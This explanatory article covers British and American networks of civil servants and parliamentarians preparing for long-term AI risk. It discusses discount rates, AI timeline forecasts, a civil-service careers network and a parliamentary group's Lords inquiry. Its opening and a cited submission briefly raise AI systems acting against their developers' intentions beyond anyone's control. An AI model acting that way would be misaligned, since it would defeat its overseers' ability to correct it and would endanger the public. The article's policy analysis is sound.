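# Building networks of civil servants and policymakers who take long-term AI risks seriously

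## Why governments rarely plan for AI risks decades ahead

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do severe harm. People could use it to design a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and AI systems could act against their developers' intentions in ways that nobody manages to stop. Preparing for this requires laws, trained staff, testing laboratories and agreements between states, and few of these can be completed within one election or budget cycle. Since about 2017, charities, universities, foundations and campaign groups in Britain and the United States have tried to win over the people in government who would have to make these preparations. They have coached civil servants, paid for fellowships (fixed-term placements in a government office, legislature or think tank), lent experts to government and briefed members of Parliament one by one.

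These networks focus on long-horizon AI risk, meaning severe harm from advanced AI that requires preparation beyond the next election or budget, regardless of when the harm might occur. A danger three years away qualifies if a country needs four years to prepare.

### The people who make AI policy

Civil servants do most of the daily work. They are permanent, politically impartial employees who advise politicians and carry out policy under them. They write options papers, draft regulations, run consultations and negotiate the details of international texts. They cannot adopt a policy their minister rejects, but they have a good deal of influence over which options the minister sees.

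The people above career civil servants change with governments. An American president fills roughly 4,000 posts with political appointees, including agency heads, who can issue rules within the powers Congress has given them. The president can also direct agencies by executive order, but a successor can revoke an order on the first day, as Donald Trump did in January 2025 with Joe Biden's order on AI. British ministers come from Parliament, bring a handful of political advisers, and decide policy within budgets the Treasury allows. In both countries, scientific advisers and outside experts have no formal power to make decisions, and their influence depends on someone asking for their advice.

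No single legislator or aide can commit a state to a policy for ten years. Legislators pass laws, approve spending and question the people who run government departments, but one member can do little alone. A British backbencher's bill seldom becomes law without the government's help, and most bills in Congress die in committee. Congressional staff do much of the drafting, and the aide who handles technology may well handle health and transport too.

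### Why distant harms lose

Members of the US House of Representatives face election every two years, and British governments at least every five. In PoliticsHome's *We must look to the long-term* (March 2020), Bambos Charalambous, a Labour member of Parliament (MP) who then chaired a cross-party group on future generations, wrote that ministers have reason to make "immediately noticeable changes in the few years they have" before an election or a reshuffle. Charalambous was campaigning for a bill and so was not neutral, but there is stronger evidence about voters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American counties' votes with federal spending on disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparedness, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented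 about fifteen dollars of later damage.

British officials also change posts every few years, American appointees often stay for only two or three, and a minister can lose office overnight. In December 2025 James Murray, then chief secretary to the Treasury, commissioned two economists to review how the British government values the future. They reported at the end of June in *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026). By October, when the Treasury acted on it, there was a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and a new chancellor, John Healey. *The Budget* (Coe, 2026) quotes a cabinet minister who that month referred to the "former" Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had led British AI policy since 2023. Any outside group that had spent three years building contacts in that department had to find out where those people now worked.

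Preparation costs money now, when urgent needs compete for it. To help fund defence in the October Budget, Healey took £3 billion from departments' capital budgets, which include spending on research and development. Coe estimates that this amounted to a 2% cut in each of the three financial years to 2030.

Many of the people who would benefit from planning for AI risks cannot vote. Some are children, some are not yet born, and many live abroad, since an engineered disease would spread beyond the country that failed to prevent it.

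Governments do sometimes plan decades ahead. In *Governing for the Long Term* (2011), the political scientist Alan Jacobs compared pension decisions in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. Politicians in all four countries faced elections, yet some governments made people pay early for benefits decades away while others postponed the cost, so elections cannot fully explain their choices. Jacobs found three conditions for what he calls policy investment. Leaders must judge that imposing the cost will not lose them office (electoral safety), believe that the sacrifice will produce a larger benefit later (expected long-term social returns), and have the power to get the policy past organised groups that would bear the cost and would rather shift it to others (institutional capacity).

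The expected return is the hardest of these to establish for AI. An actuary can tell a minister roughly how many pensioners there will be in 2060, because those people are already alive. Nobody can give a comparable figure for the harm a testing laboratory would prevent, and much of the coaching and briefing is meant to make up for that. Electoral safety improves if the opposition shares the concern, which is one reason to recruit across parties. Capacity depends on the constitution. A British government with a solid majority can usually pass its bills, while 41 of the 100 US senators can block most legislation. AI companies can afford to lobby in both capitals.

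### What £100 million in fifty years is worth today

Officials weigh present costs against later benefits using a formal method called discounting. In Britain, the rules are in the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for appraising public projects, policies and regulations. Under HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (February 2026), the rate was 3.5% a year for the first 30 years and 3% for years 31 to 75, after removing inflation. To value £100 million that arrives in 50 years, an official divides it by 1.035 thirty times and then by 1.03 twenty times, which gives £19.7 million. A scheme that cost £25 million now would therefore fail this test even if it were certain to save £100 million in 2076.

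The 3.5% was a sum:

rate = δ + L + μg = 0.5% + 1.0% + (1.0 × 2.0%) = 3.5%

Here δ is the preference for having things sooner. The product μg reflects growth. If people grow 2% richer every year (g), an extra pound does less for them later, and μ measures how much less. L is an allowance for catastrophes unconnected with the project. The more likely the Treasury thinks these catastrophes are, the less weight it gives the future, which is awkward for anyone worried about disasters.

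These rates are out of date. Healey cut the headline rate to 3% in the October Budget, which the University of York (2026) described as the first significant change to the Treasury's discounting rules in 25 years. The present value of £100 million in 50 years now depends on the rate after year 30. Freeman and Groom recommended 2.5% for that period, which gives £25.1 million; a rate of 3% throughout gives £22.8 million. Ministers accepted 15 of Freeman and Groom's 23 recommendations in full and five in part.

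Freeman and Groom also reversed the treatment of catastrophe by taking half a point off the basic rate for rare disasters, on the grounds that a society that might become poor has more reason to save. They proposed a much lower rate for "social insurance", meaning public action against severe risks to the whole of society that pays off most in a deep economic decline. Their examples are pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks. A programme against AI catastrophe might qualify for that rate, but its sponsors would have to persuade the Treasury. Their case would be weaker if the danger came during an economic boom that AI had produced.

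| Rates used | Value today of £100 million in 50 years |
|---|---|
| February 2026 guidance: 3.5%, then 3% from year 31 | £19.7 million |
| 3% throughout | £22.8 million |
| February 2026 guidance with no impatience term | £24.8 million |
| Freeman and Groom's standard rates: 3%, then 2.5% | £25.1 million |
| Freeman and Groom's social insurance rates: 1.5%, then 1% | £52.4 million |

Some economists object to counting impatience at all. The Stern Review of climate economics (2006) argued that this was ethically indefensible when a policy irreversibly shifts wealth from future people to present ones. The February guidance therefore called for a second calculation without the impatience term when a project runs beyond 50 years. CETEx, a research centre at the London School of Economics, argued in 2026 for setting the term to zero. Freeman and Groom kept it at 0.5%. They would drop the second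 calculation and have officials publish the undiscounted benefits year by year, so that ministers can openly debate fairness between generations.

The discount rate matters less for AI than this dispute suggests. Suppose a programme cut the chance of a £1 trillion loss in 50 years' time by one percentage point. The expected saving is £10 billion, which even at February's rates is worth almost £2 billion today, enough to justify a large programme. But nobody knows how to measure that one-point reduction. A better appraisal score also doesn't guarantee funding, since the chancellor who lowered the discount rate cut capital budgets in the same Budget.

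### How the forecasts have moved

When the first of these networks formed, it was reasonable to discuss AI over a span of fifty years. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers' pooled answers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. When Grace and colleagues repeated the survey with a larger group in 2023, the even-chance date was 2047.

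Some forecasters now measure AI timelines in months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", the date by which he thinks it as likely as not to have arrived, from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would sooner dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from August, brought its dates forward only a little. A larger change came in November, when the "Q3.5 Timelines Update" reported a unanimous judgment that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately and substantially slowed the work.

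The AI Futures Project is a small group that has moved its dates both earlier and later. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that the economic and social effects would take decades to arrive, because firms, professions and public bodies change slowly however fast the models improve. The models have improved very fast since, which counts against anyone who expected the technology to stall. But it does not settle Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which is mostly about how quickly people adopt a technology.

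A government can decide when to start preparing for a harm from AI without first settling when the harm will arrive. How long preparation takes is a separate question, and governments are slow to act even on small matters. The growth figure in the UK's old discount rate, as Freeman and Groom note, was an average for 1949 to 1999. Revising the rate took a general review of the Green Book in 2025, six months of expert work and four more months for ministers to respond. The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024, with most of its duties due later still.

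An official can doubt forecasts that AI will become dangerous soon and still want to start preparing now. If a licensing system for AI developers would take five years to build, an official who expects the danger around 2046 may feel free to wait. But if the same official sees a one-in-five chance that the danger comes by 2031, waiting means accepting that same chance of having nothing ready.

Governments that start early risk preparing for the wrong thing. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models like those behind ChatGPT, so legislators had to add them partway through the negotiations. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should favor building a general ability to absorb shocks over designing controls around one predicted kind of AI.

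If the short forecasts are right, some of the usual obstacles matter less. At 3% a year, discounting reduces the value of a benefit five years away by only about 14%, and the people at risk are today's voters. But turnover and slow procedure matter more, because a reshuffle can use up half the remaining time.

### Three approaches, and who has paid

Placing new people in government is the most direct response to a shortage of knowledge. For example, a foundation might pay for a fellow in a senator's office, a university might lend a researcher to an agency, or a government unit might hire engineers from AI companies. A well-placed expert can be useful within weeks but may leave within a year or two, and when an outside body pays the salary, colleagues will want to know what it hopes to get.

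Briefings, courses, career advice and groups of like-minded colleagues are ways to persuade people already in government, who hold power now or may hold it later. This work is cheap, but an election can vote out many of the people persuaded, and a sympathetic official may still do nothing. Its value also depends on forecasts of when the important decisions will be made. Coaching a graduate who might run a department in twenty years is worth much less if those decisions fall in the next three.

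Some governments try to keep concern for the long term from depending on particular people by creating an institution with a lasting duty. Charalambous pointed to Wales, where a 2015 Act set up a commissioner for future generations, and to bodies in Finland and Hungary. Such a law is hard to pass because it needs all of Jacobs's conditions at once, and the institution it creates can later be weakened. Hungary folded its independent ombudsman for future generations into a general human-rights office in 2012, four years after the first ombudsman took up the post.

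Philanthropists have paid for much of the work of placing specialists in government and persuading policymakers. Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is a leading funder of AI safety work. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The foundation has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by using evidence and reasoning. Many of the movement's members give priority to AI risk. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has been another large donor to the field. Taxpayers pay when a government hires the specialists itself or creates a permanent body.

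## A careers network inside the British civil service

In 2017 a group of British civil servants started an informal network, the High Impact Policy Engine (HIPE). They believed that officials could do enormous good and that nobody was helping them work out how. HIPE later became Impactful Government Careers (IGC), a small organisation outside government that coaches serving officials and people who want to join them. *Impactful Government Careers*, an entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, lists IGC's activities as workshops, events, research and one-on-one coaching.

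One full-time director ran IGC with some volunteers for about 18 months. IGC then told effective altruists that it had money for roughly two full-time staff over the next 12 to 18 months, but did not name the funder. The civil service had the equivalent of 524,000 full-time staff in March 2026, according to Markson's *Civil service headcount rises to 524,000* (2026).

AI was only one of IGC's concerns. IGC took its priorities partly from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of effective altruism. The charity's top five problems were then AI, pandemics, nuclear war, conflict between great powers and climate change. If IGC coached someone into a good climate job, that would count as a success for IGC but do nothing to prepare Britain for AI.

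It is unclear whether Impactful Government Careers (IGC) still operates. The forum entry dates from October 2023. IGC's old request form, *Impactful Government career coaching*, redirects officials to a newer one, and its undated *Mailing list Sign Up* form still offers one-on-one support and networking. Neither form shows that anyone is coaching today, and an organisation this small can stop work without announcing it.

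### Finding a post, winning it and using it

IGC's first service was to help people find influential posts. Job adverts give the grade, department and duties, but these are a poor guide to how much the postholder will decide. Adverts typically stay open for only two weeks. An official who chooses badly may discover the mistake three to six months later and then have to wait before applying elsewhere. IGC offered to filter vacancies and introduce applicants to people who knew the teams.

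80,000 Hours' *Policy-oriented government jobs*, which draws on interviews with eight civil servants and a few other insiders, suggests criteria for such a filter. It recommends policy jobs over specialist work in statistics or social research, and favours the Treasury, the Cabinet Office and Number 10. The ideal minister cares enough about a subject to want change but not enough to manage the details. One Treasury official told the charity that she had determined how £250 million was spent by persuading senior colleagues while ministers were looking only at larger sums. A job outside policy can matter as much. The forum post *Ideological tensions between Effective Altruism and the UK* gives the example of the commercial team that worked on Covid vaccines.

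This kind of advice goes out of date quickly. 80,000 Hours wrote most of its guide while Britain was preparing to leave the European Union, and one interviewee expected much future AI policy work to happen in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. That work went instead to the now "former" Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

The second service was help with applications. Kirsten, a civil servant who wrote a guide for the same forum, explained that most vacancies are open only to existing officials, who can apply after a probation period of about six months. Assessors score candidates on set "behaviours", such as communicating and influencing. A candidate may have 250 words to describe one occasion when they showed a behaviour, and if they fail the most important behaviour, nobody reads the rest. Kirsten advised giving only one example for each behaviour and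 including a verifiable and preferably impressive result, such as recruiting twice as many students to a society as the year before. The criteria and the interview method are public, so a coach mostly supplies practice and feedback, although IGC also promised the "tricks of the trade". Britain's AI Security Institute has avoided much of this process by hiring specialists under an exception to the normal rules.

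Thirdly, IGC helped officials do more in their existing jobs. It offered support with negotiation, communication and reasoning under uncertainty, and connected officials with outside experts and like-minded colleagues. It was also considering a website that would rank government jobs, a training fellowship, and a research service to give busy officials evidence on promising policies. American programmes go further by paying people's salaries while they work in government.

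IGC did not say how many people it had helped into posts. It planned to judge its work with methods such as a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities. Staff would estimate how likely each step was, from a coaching session to a better policy, and revise the numbers as evidence came in. Outsiders could then see IGC's estimates, but to judge whether the coaching worked, they would also need to know what the same officials would have achieved without it.

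### Is a 1% chance worth $140 million?

IGC argued that even a 1% chance of improving the effectiveness of 1% of British public spending could be worth about $140 million a year. The figure implies total spending of $1.4 trillion, which is roughly what the whole British public sector spends:

1% × 1% × $1.4 trillion = $140 million

One percent of the total is $14 billion. The calculation counts all of that as gain, as though the money had achieved nothing before or now achieved twice as much, when it should also multiply by the size of the improvement. 80,000 Hours guessed, from what it called rough impressions, that a talented official could improve how well a budget is spent by 1% to 10%. With that range, IGC's figure falls to between $1.4 million and $14 million.

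| Improvement in the $14 billion | Expected gain a year, at a 1% chance |
|---|---|
| 100%, as IGC's figure implies | $140 million |
| 10% | $14 million |
| 1% | $1.4 million |
| 1%, if half would have happened anyway | $0.7 million |

The starting total is also too high, since it includes pensions and debt interest, which coached officials won't redirect. *How high impact are UK policy career paths*, another forum post, estimates that policy officials might influence £8.5 billion in total. That is £340,000 for each of about 25,000 officials. IGC hoped to improve the spending of over £10 billion, which is more than all the government's policy officials together might influence by that estimate. If IGC coached 100 of them and each spent their share 1% to 10% better, the gain would be between £340,000 and £3.4 million a year.

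That could still be worth the money. If IGC cost $250,000 a year and success meant making $14 billion of spending 1% more effective, it would need only a 0.18% chance of success to cover its costs. But nobody can tell whether the chance is closer to 1% or 0.01%, and at 0.01% the expected gain is $14,000.

Coaching also changes who gets a job, and the benefit depends on how much better the person IGC helped does it than the person who would otherwise have been appointed. *How high impact are UK policy career paths* suggests that it is common for some junior officials to be two to five times as effective as others, with less variation in the more powerful parts of government. If so, the choice of candidate makes less difference in those more powerful parts. 80,000 Hours adds that an influential official with poor judgement can leave things worse than they would have been.

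Budgets are an odd measure for AI policy. A rule that makes companies test their models before release might cost the Treasury very little and do a lot of good, or do harm if the test is badly designed.

### Officials who keep moving

A network that places people in government also has to cope with frequent job changes. Total departures fell in the year to March 2026, although voluntary exits quadrupled, according to Civil Service World's *Civil Service Statistics*. The National Audit Office expects more than 8,500 officials to leave under exit schemes by the end of March 2027. Those figures exclude officials who moved to another department. In 2023–24, 7.5% of officials left government, according to Civil Service World's *Proportion of officials leaving the civil service falls*, while transfers between departments reached a record. The Independent reported that leavers and transfers together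 came to just under 13%, which doesn't include moves between teams in the same department.

Staff turnover is above average in the departments that matter most to IGC. *Moving on*, a 2019 report by the Institute for Government, found that managers across Whitehall stayed in post for less than two years. The Treasury and the Cabinet Office, two of the departments 80,000 Hours recommends, were among those losing a quarter of their staff each year. The institute has since blamed pay structures that encourage people to move. An official who has spent eighteen months learning how AI companies test their models may therefore take a job in transport, leaving a successor to learn the subject from scratch.

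Moving jobs often helps a newcomer get into AI policy. An official who replied to Kirsten's guide suggested using the first job to learn how government works and looking for influence later, because the civil service expects people to move around. A network can also keep members in touch after they change departments, so a new AI official can at least find their predecessor.

80,000 Hours estimated that a graduate trainee needs about four years to reach grade 7, a middle-management rank, and about 15 to enter the senior civil service. At that pace, a graduate who joined when HIPE started in 2017 would become a senior official around 2032. Several of the forecasts described earlier put the decisive advances in AI before then, so coaching people who are already senior looks like the better use of a small budget.

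### Can a network with shared priorities be impartial?

The Civil Service Code requires officials to base their advice on evidence and not to let personal political views determine it. An official who worries about AI breaks neither rule, since the issue is not associated with any one party.

A careers network with no party allegiance may still make the advice ministers receive less independent. If a minister asks the Treasury, the Cabinet Office and the department in charge of AI for separate opinions on a licensing scheme, and the officials who reply all belong to one network, the minister may hear the same opinion three times and mistake it for independent agreement. The problem would be worse if those officials had helped one another get their jobs. IGC's founding aims included building trust between people who could help each other have more impact, while civil service recruiters try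 to keep such personal connections from influencing appointments.

IGC said that officials advise and ministers decide. It said it promoted no political view and wanted ministers to receive better-informed advice. It thought that if a minister's aims were harmful, an official who cared about the consequences could suggest the least damaging way to pursue them. An official who could not accept the policy could get advice from IGC on where else to work. 80,000 Hours likewise tells officials never to lie to a minister for the sake of a better outcome, because the system depends on ministers being able to trust officials.

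The answer that the minister decides fits badly with the reasons both organisations give for joining, because it is less convincing the more discretion an official has. 80,000 Hours recommends the civil service largely because ministers don't have time to manage everything, so officials settle a good deal themselves. In its £250 million example, ministers were not examining the choice at all.

Still, the objection would also apply to many groups that nobody minds. Treasury economists share a training and a set of assumptions, and ministers know roughly what to expect from them. IGC's mailing-list form invited officials to sign up with their government email addresses if they felt comfortable, which suggests that IGC wasn't trying to keep the network secret. Coaching someone for an interview seems harmless. The research service that IGC was considering raises a harder question, because an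 outside body with its own priorities would have been supplying the evidence on which officials based their advice. Ministers and colleagues would need to know where that evidence came from.

### Careers advice as a way to spread beliefs

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, studied careers advice as one way people who worry about AI pass on their ideas. Ahmed told Hendrix, in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (2024), that the work began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was putting large sums into the field through the FTX Future Fund. The fund dissolved later that year after his exchange went bankrupt. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography, a close observation of the group's practices. The researchers also looked at web forums,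 AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions.

They concluded that effective altruists, people who study threats to human survival and AI safety researchers had merged into a single "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. In their account, each of the community's activities supports the others. A student reads *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on AI, joins a campus group, follows the forums, takes careers advice and gets a job at an AI company or a policy organisation. The former student then helps to shape what journalists and officials believe.

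In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed described how 80,000 Hours ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are, then uses its job board to direct people towards those that score well. The jobs it recommended for reducing AI risk came to include posts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government. Ahmed found most of the people she interviewed very earnest, and some said they liked the community without accepting all its ideas. Others came for the money, including a few computer science professors who took Future Fund grants to free themselves from teaching and, Ahmed said, did not look into the ideology behind them.

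The study gives a convincing account of how a belief can spread from a forum to a government office. This does not settle whether the belief is true, since people also learn true things from friends and careers advisers. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth, including the academics and campaigners who work on AI's present harms, so their evidence cannot show that the AI safety community is more closed than its rivals. They also did not measure what happened to the advice that officials gave after coaching, which someone judging IGC would most want to know.

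Ahmed was also sceptical of the beliefs themselves and called many of the fears speculative. AI has advanced quickly since then, which makes it harder to dismiss the people who expected this, though being right about the speed of AI doesn't mean they will give ministers good advice.

### How closed is the field?

People inside the field have made similar complaints. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, published in the AI publication Transformer, described researchers who share funders, offices, homes and sometimes partners, and who often publish on forums without outside review. Coefficient Giving, which had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024, is also Transformer's main funder, so this criticism came from within the same funding network. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked researchers outside universities why they avoided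 the usual academic venues. One common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

Researchers who defend these habits mostly point to speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been hiring for a new team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. These points are reasonable for a small research group with a deadline, but they carry less weight in a government department, which must be able to justify its appointments and advice to people who don't share its assumptions.

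The slow civil service application that IGC coached people through has an advantage here. Assessors who may never have heard of effective altruism score each candidate against published criteria, and according to Kirsten they ignore where someone took a master's degree. A recruit who gets through has persuaded strangers of their general ability, though their opinions about AI may never come up.

The argument about insularity has continued through 2026. *Whose Safety?* (2026) calls the field "dynamic, yet insular" and criticizes AI companies for writing their safety frameworks without democratic deliberation. It also repeats Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres's claim that the movement's ideas descend from eugenics. That history may explain whom the field has neglected, but it has no bearing on whether a model can help someone make a weapon. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*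 makes a more practical proposal, a code of conduct that would require researchers to share their materials and disclose the results of attempts to break their own systems, so that outsiders could check claims that now rest heavily on trust and reputation.

Some of the movement's own recruiters worry that newcomers accept its conclusions without understanding the arguments. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a forum post, describes people who leave a discussion confused by the arguments but believing the conclusion. Its author accepts that they might still do useful work. Perhaps they could in a laboratory, under someone who understands the reasoning. But an official who recommends spending money on AI risk will eventually have to explain why to a minister or a Treasury colleague, without that kind of help.

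## A parliamentary group for future generations

Officials can influence the advice ministers hear in private, but it takes members of Parliament to question ministers in public and set up inquiries into their work. According to *A little bit of funding goes a long way* (Hilton, 2021), two Cambridge students, Tildy Stokes and Natalie Jones, founded a group in autumn 2017 to interest MPs and peers (members of the House of Lords) in people not yet born. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research centre that studies threats to humanity's survival, helped set it up and supplied the first secretariat. Bambos Charalambous, the Labour MP who wrote about ministers' short horizons, was its first vice-chair and later its chair.

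The idea came from research that Jones had done with two other students, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan, on how countries represent future generations. FDSD's *All parties for tomorrow* (2018) explains that a parliamentary group was the first of their seven recommendations and that they meant it as a starting point. They also wanted an assessment of long-term risks for every bill and, eventually, a formal committee of both Houses. Their paper listed AI among the possible causes of catastrophe. At the group's first meeting, Simon Beard, a CSER researcher, told members that it might be many years before anyone knew the true potential of technologies like AI, but that people were in a strong position to influence their development now.

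An all-party parliamentary group (APPG) is an informal cross-party group of MPs and peers who share an interest. It has to hold meetings and keep a list of members, and it can invite experts, publish research and encourage its members to raise a subject in debates. It cannot make a minister attend, demand a document or amend a bill, and the government does not have to answer anything it publishes. Parliament gives it no money, so a charity or company often pays for the secretariat. A select committee has far more power. It has paid clerks, can summon witnesses and demand documents, and gets a government reply to its recommendations.

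### A hundred members on a small budget

Students and volunteers ran the group until March 2019, when Sam Hilton, a former civil servant with a background in effective altruism, and Caroline Baylon, who came from defence and think tanks, took over with about £30,000. Hilton worked four days a week and Baylon one. Hilton's *APPG on Future Generations impact report* (2020), posted on the EA Forum under the username weeatquince, puts the cost of the first 15 months at £38,000, or about £80,000 if the two had been paid what they could have earned elsewhere. Most funders were close to effective altruism or worked on existential risk. One was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose largest donor is Jaan Tallinn.

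Membership grew from 23 parliamentarians in March 2019 to 100 in January 2021. Hilton compared the job to being a personal assistant who also sets the direction. It mostly meant finding members who already wanted something similar, then inviting speakers, booking rooms and writing things for them.

Joining such a list requires very little of a parliamentarian. Brian and Hilton (2021), in *APPG for Future Generations Impact report*, counted 108 members by June 2021, including 38 from Labour and 29 Conservatives, but thought only seven MPs were highly engaged. A typical event drew 13 parliamentarians. That is still a respectable turnout for a subject with no voters behind it, and seven willing MPs can secure a debate.

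The secretariat spent about a quarter of its time on a bill from Lord Bird, the founder of *The Big Issue* magazine, who co-chaired the group. The bill would have created a UK commissioner for future generations and required an assessment of how each change in tax, spending or policy would affect those generations. In March 2020 the government said it could not support the bill as it stood. Brian and Hilton later advised the group to put less effort into it and look for smaller changes in the same direction.

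The secretariat described itself as a source of impartial support and not a lobby group, but that distinction was hard to maintain. Its staff drafted speaking notes and newspaper articles for MPs, and aimed to find five members willing to submit parliamentary questions "for us". They published all this, and the members could refuse. But MPs who deliver speeches drafted by an outside secretariat should know who pays its staff.

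### The Lords inquiry on extreme risks

Covid gave the group its best opportunity. In 2020 the secretariat, working with Lord Rees, a co-founder of CSER, and 16 other members, asked the House of Lords for a committee on how Britain prepares for disasters. The Lords agreed, making it one of only three temporary inquiry committees they set up that year. Hilton wrote that nobody else was calling for an investigation of risk management as a whole. That may be right, but in the first months of a pandemic the Lords might well have examined something similar anyway.

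The committee began work in October 2020 and heard from 85 witnesses. Three of its 12 members had ties to CSER: Rees and two visiting researchers, Lord Browne and Lord Triesman. Beard gave evidence, as did researchers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had worked with the group. People from the same circle had therefore helped to request the inquiry, sat on the committee and testified to it. This is close to the problem of a minister hearing one opinion from three officials. However, members declared their interests publicly, and most of the evidence came from people outside the circle, including insurers, engineers, regulators and military officers.

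In his submission to the committee, *Three lines of defence*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. He put the chance from AI that does not share human aims at one in ten, three times his figure for engineered pandemics, and stressed that these were rough personal estimates. He proposed eight new risk units across government. The AI unit would have had three officials and cost £260,000 a year. It would have tracked AI progress, supported safety research and brought technical experts into government. The submission also included extracts from a paper on risk management by Hilton and Baylon.

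The committee questioned witnesses about AI, but none of the 59 conclusions and recommendations in the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) mentions it. The members decided that Britain could not forecast every disaster and should build up a general ability to withstand them. Several of their proposals would still have helped with AI:

- The National Security Risk Assessment, the government's confidential list of dangers to plan for, should look five years ahead instead of two. Unlikely, slow-moving and especially serious risks should also get a 15-year assessment.
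- Planners should keep a short separate list of risks with very severe consequences.
- An independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience, under a new Government Chief Risk Officer, should audit departments' plans.
- The Treasury should stop discouraging spending on prevention. The committee specifically blamed the discount rates in the Green Book.

The case for general preparation was easy to make in 2021. In 2017 the government's public risk register had said that a new infectious disease might kill up to 100 people in Britain. By January 2023 about 211,000 had died in the pandemic, as the House of Lords (2023) heard at the start of its debate on the inquiry. Stronger hospitals and power grids would also limit the damage from an attack planned with AI's help, but they would do little to stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. Preventing that requires people who know how to test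 models.

### What the government did

The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (March 2022) answered 30 recommendations. Ministers accepted nine, agreed "with the principle" of 18, rejected two and left one to a review already under way. One of the rejected recommendations would have required operators of critical infrastructure to publish audited plans for staying open in a crisis, and the other would have paid volunteers for working days they missed in an emergency.

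The 18 agreements in principle included some of the most important proposals. Ministers put off a decision on the new office and the chief risk officer until other reviews had finished. They extended the risk assessment to as much as five years for some dangers, but said that beyond two years the uncertainty about malicious acts was too great. A terrorist's use of AI to make a weapon would presumably count as malicious, so its assessment would stay at two years. Ministers did not commit to any 15-year assessments.

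The committee ceased to exist when it published its findings, according to the House of Lords, so its members could not press them as a committee. The full House did not debate the findings until 13 months later.

In *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*, Hilton, writing as weeatquince (2025), looked at the results again nearly four years after the government's reply. The public risk register had become more detailed, covered longer periods and relied less on a single "reasonable worst case". The government had appointed a head of resilience but given the post no statutory powers. The register still left out very unlikely but severe dangers, including the worst AI risks, although officials discussed AI in a separate analysis of chronic risks and the government was funding AI safety research.

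Hilton also found no public change to spending rules that would help long-term resilience. The chancellor cut the discount rate less than a year later, after Freeman and Groom's review.

### How the secretariat scored its own influence

Many campaign groups report how many meetings they held or how often newspapers mentioned them. The secretariat tried to score actual changes in policy, using three measures:

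- **Impact** is low, medium or high, depending on how far the change advances the organisation's long-term goals.
- **Attribution** is the organisation's share of all the useful work that outside groups did to bring the change about. The shares add up to 100%.
- **Counterfactual** is the probability that the change would not have happened without the organisation. These figures can add up to more than 100%. If ten groups each took a step that nobody else would have taken, and the change needed all ten, each can claim 100%.

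One of the secretariat's own examples was the government's public promise in March 2021 "to review our approach to risk assessment". Hilton and Baylon's paper on this subject had reached several officials. Cabinet Office staff privately promised a review in November 2020, and a deputy national security adviser later thanked Hilton by letter for contributing. Brian and Hilton rated the impact as high, with 85% attribution and a 67% counterfactual.

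Suppose, purely for illustration, that the review was worth £1 million to Britain. The two percentages answer different questions:

credit for the work = 85% × £1,000,000 = £850,000

expected difference made = 67% × £1,000,000 = £670,000

A donor deciding whether to support this one group should use the second figure. A donor who funds several groups could count the same £670,000 more than once, because each group may claim it. Multiplying the percentages, which Brian and Hilton did not do, is a rough way to divide the credit and gives this group 57%, or £570,000.

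The secretariat arrived at the 67% after revising its estimate of the chance that the government would have held such a review anyway. Before writing the paper, it would have put that chance at less than 10%. After succeeding so easily, it raised the estimate to 33%, because it suspected that officials had been planning something similar. Ministers' reply to the Lords a year later strengthens that suspicion, because they said they had already identified many of the committee's improvements through their own exercises and other reports.

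### The claims five years later

In the 2020 report, Hilton claimed the Lords committee as the group's one significant success and said that it had not yet changed any policy or law. The 2021 report was more confident, with two new policy successes and an estimate of one success for about every £35,000. The 2025 review lowered most of the scores.

| Change in policy | Original claim | Review in December 2025 |
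|---|---|---|
| Lords committee on risk planning | 2020: one significant success, no percentages | Scored together with the promise below |
| Government promise to review risk assessment | 2021: high impact, 85% attribution, 67% counterfactual | Medium impact, 50% attribution, 67% counterfactual |
| Scottish plans for a future generations commissioner | 2021: medium impact, 95% attribution, 95% counterfactual | Low impact, 45% attribution, 95% counterfactual |

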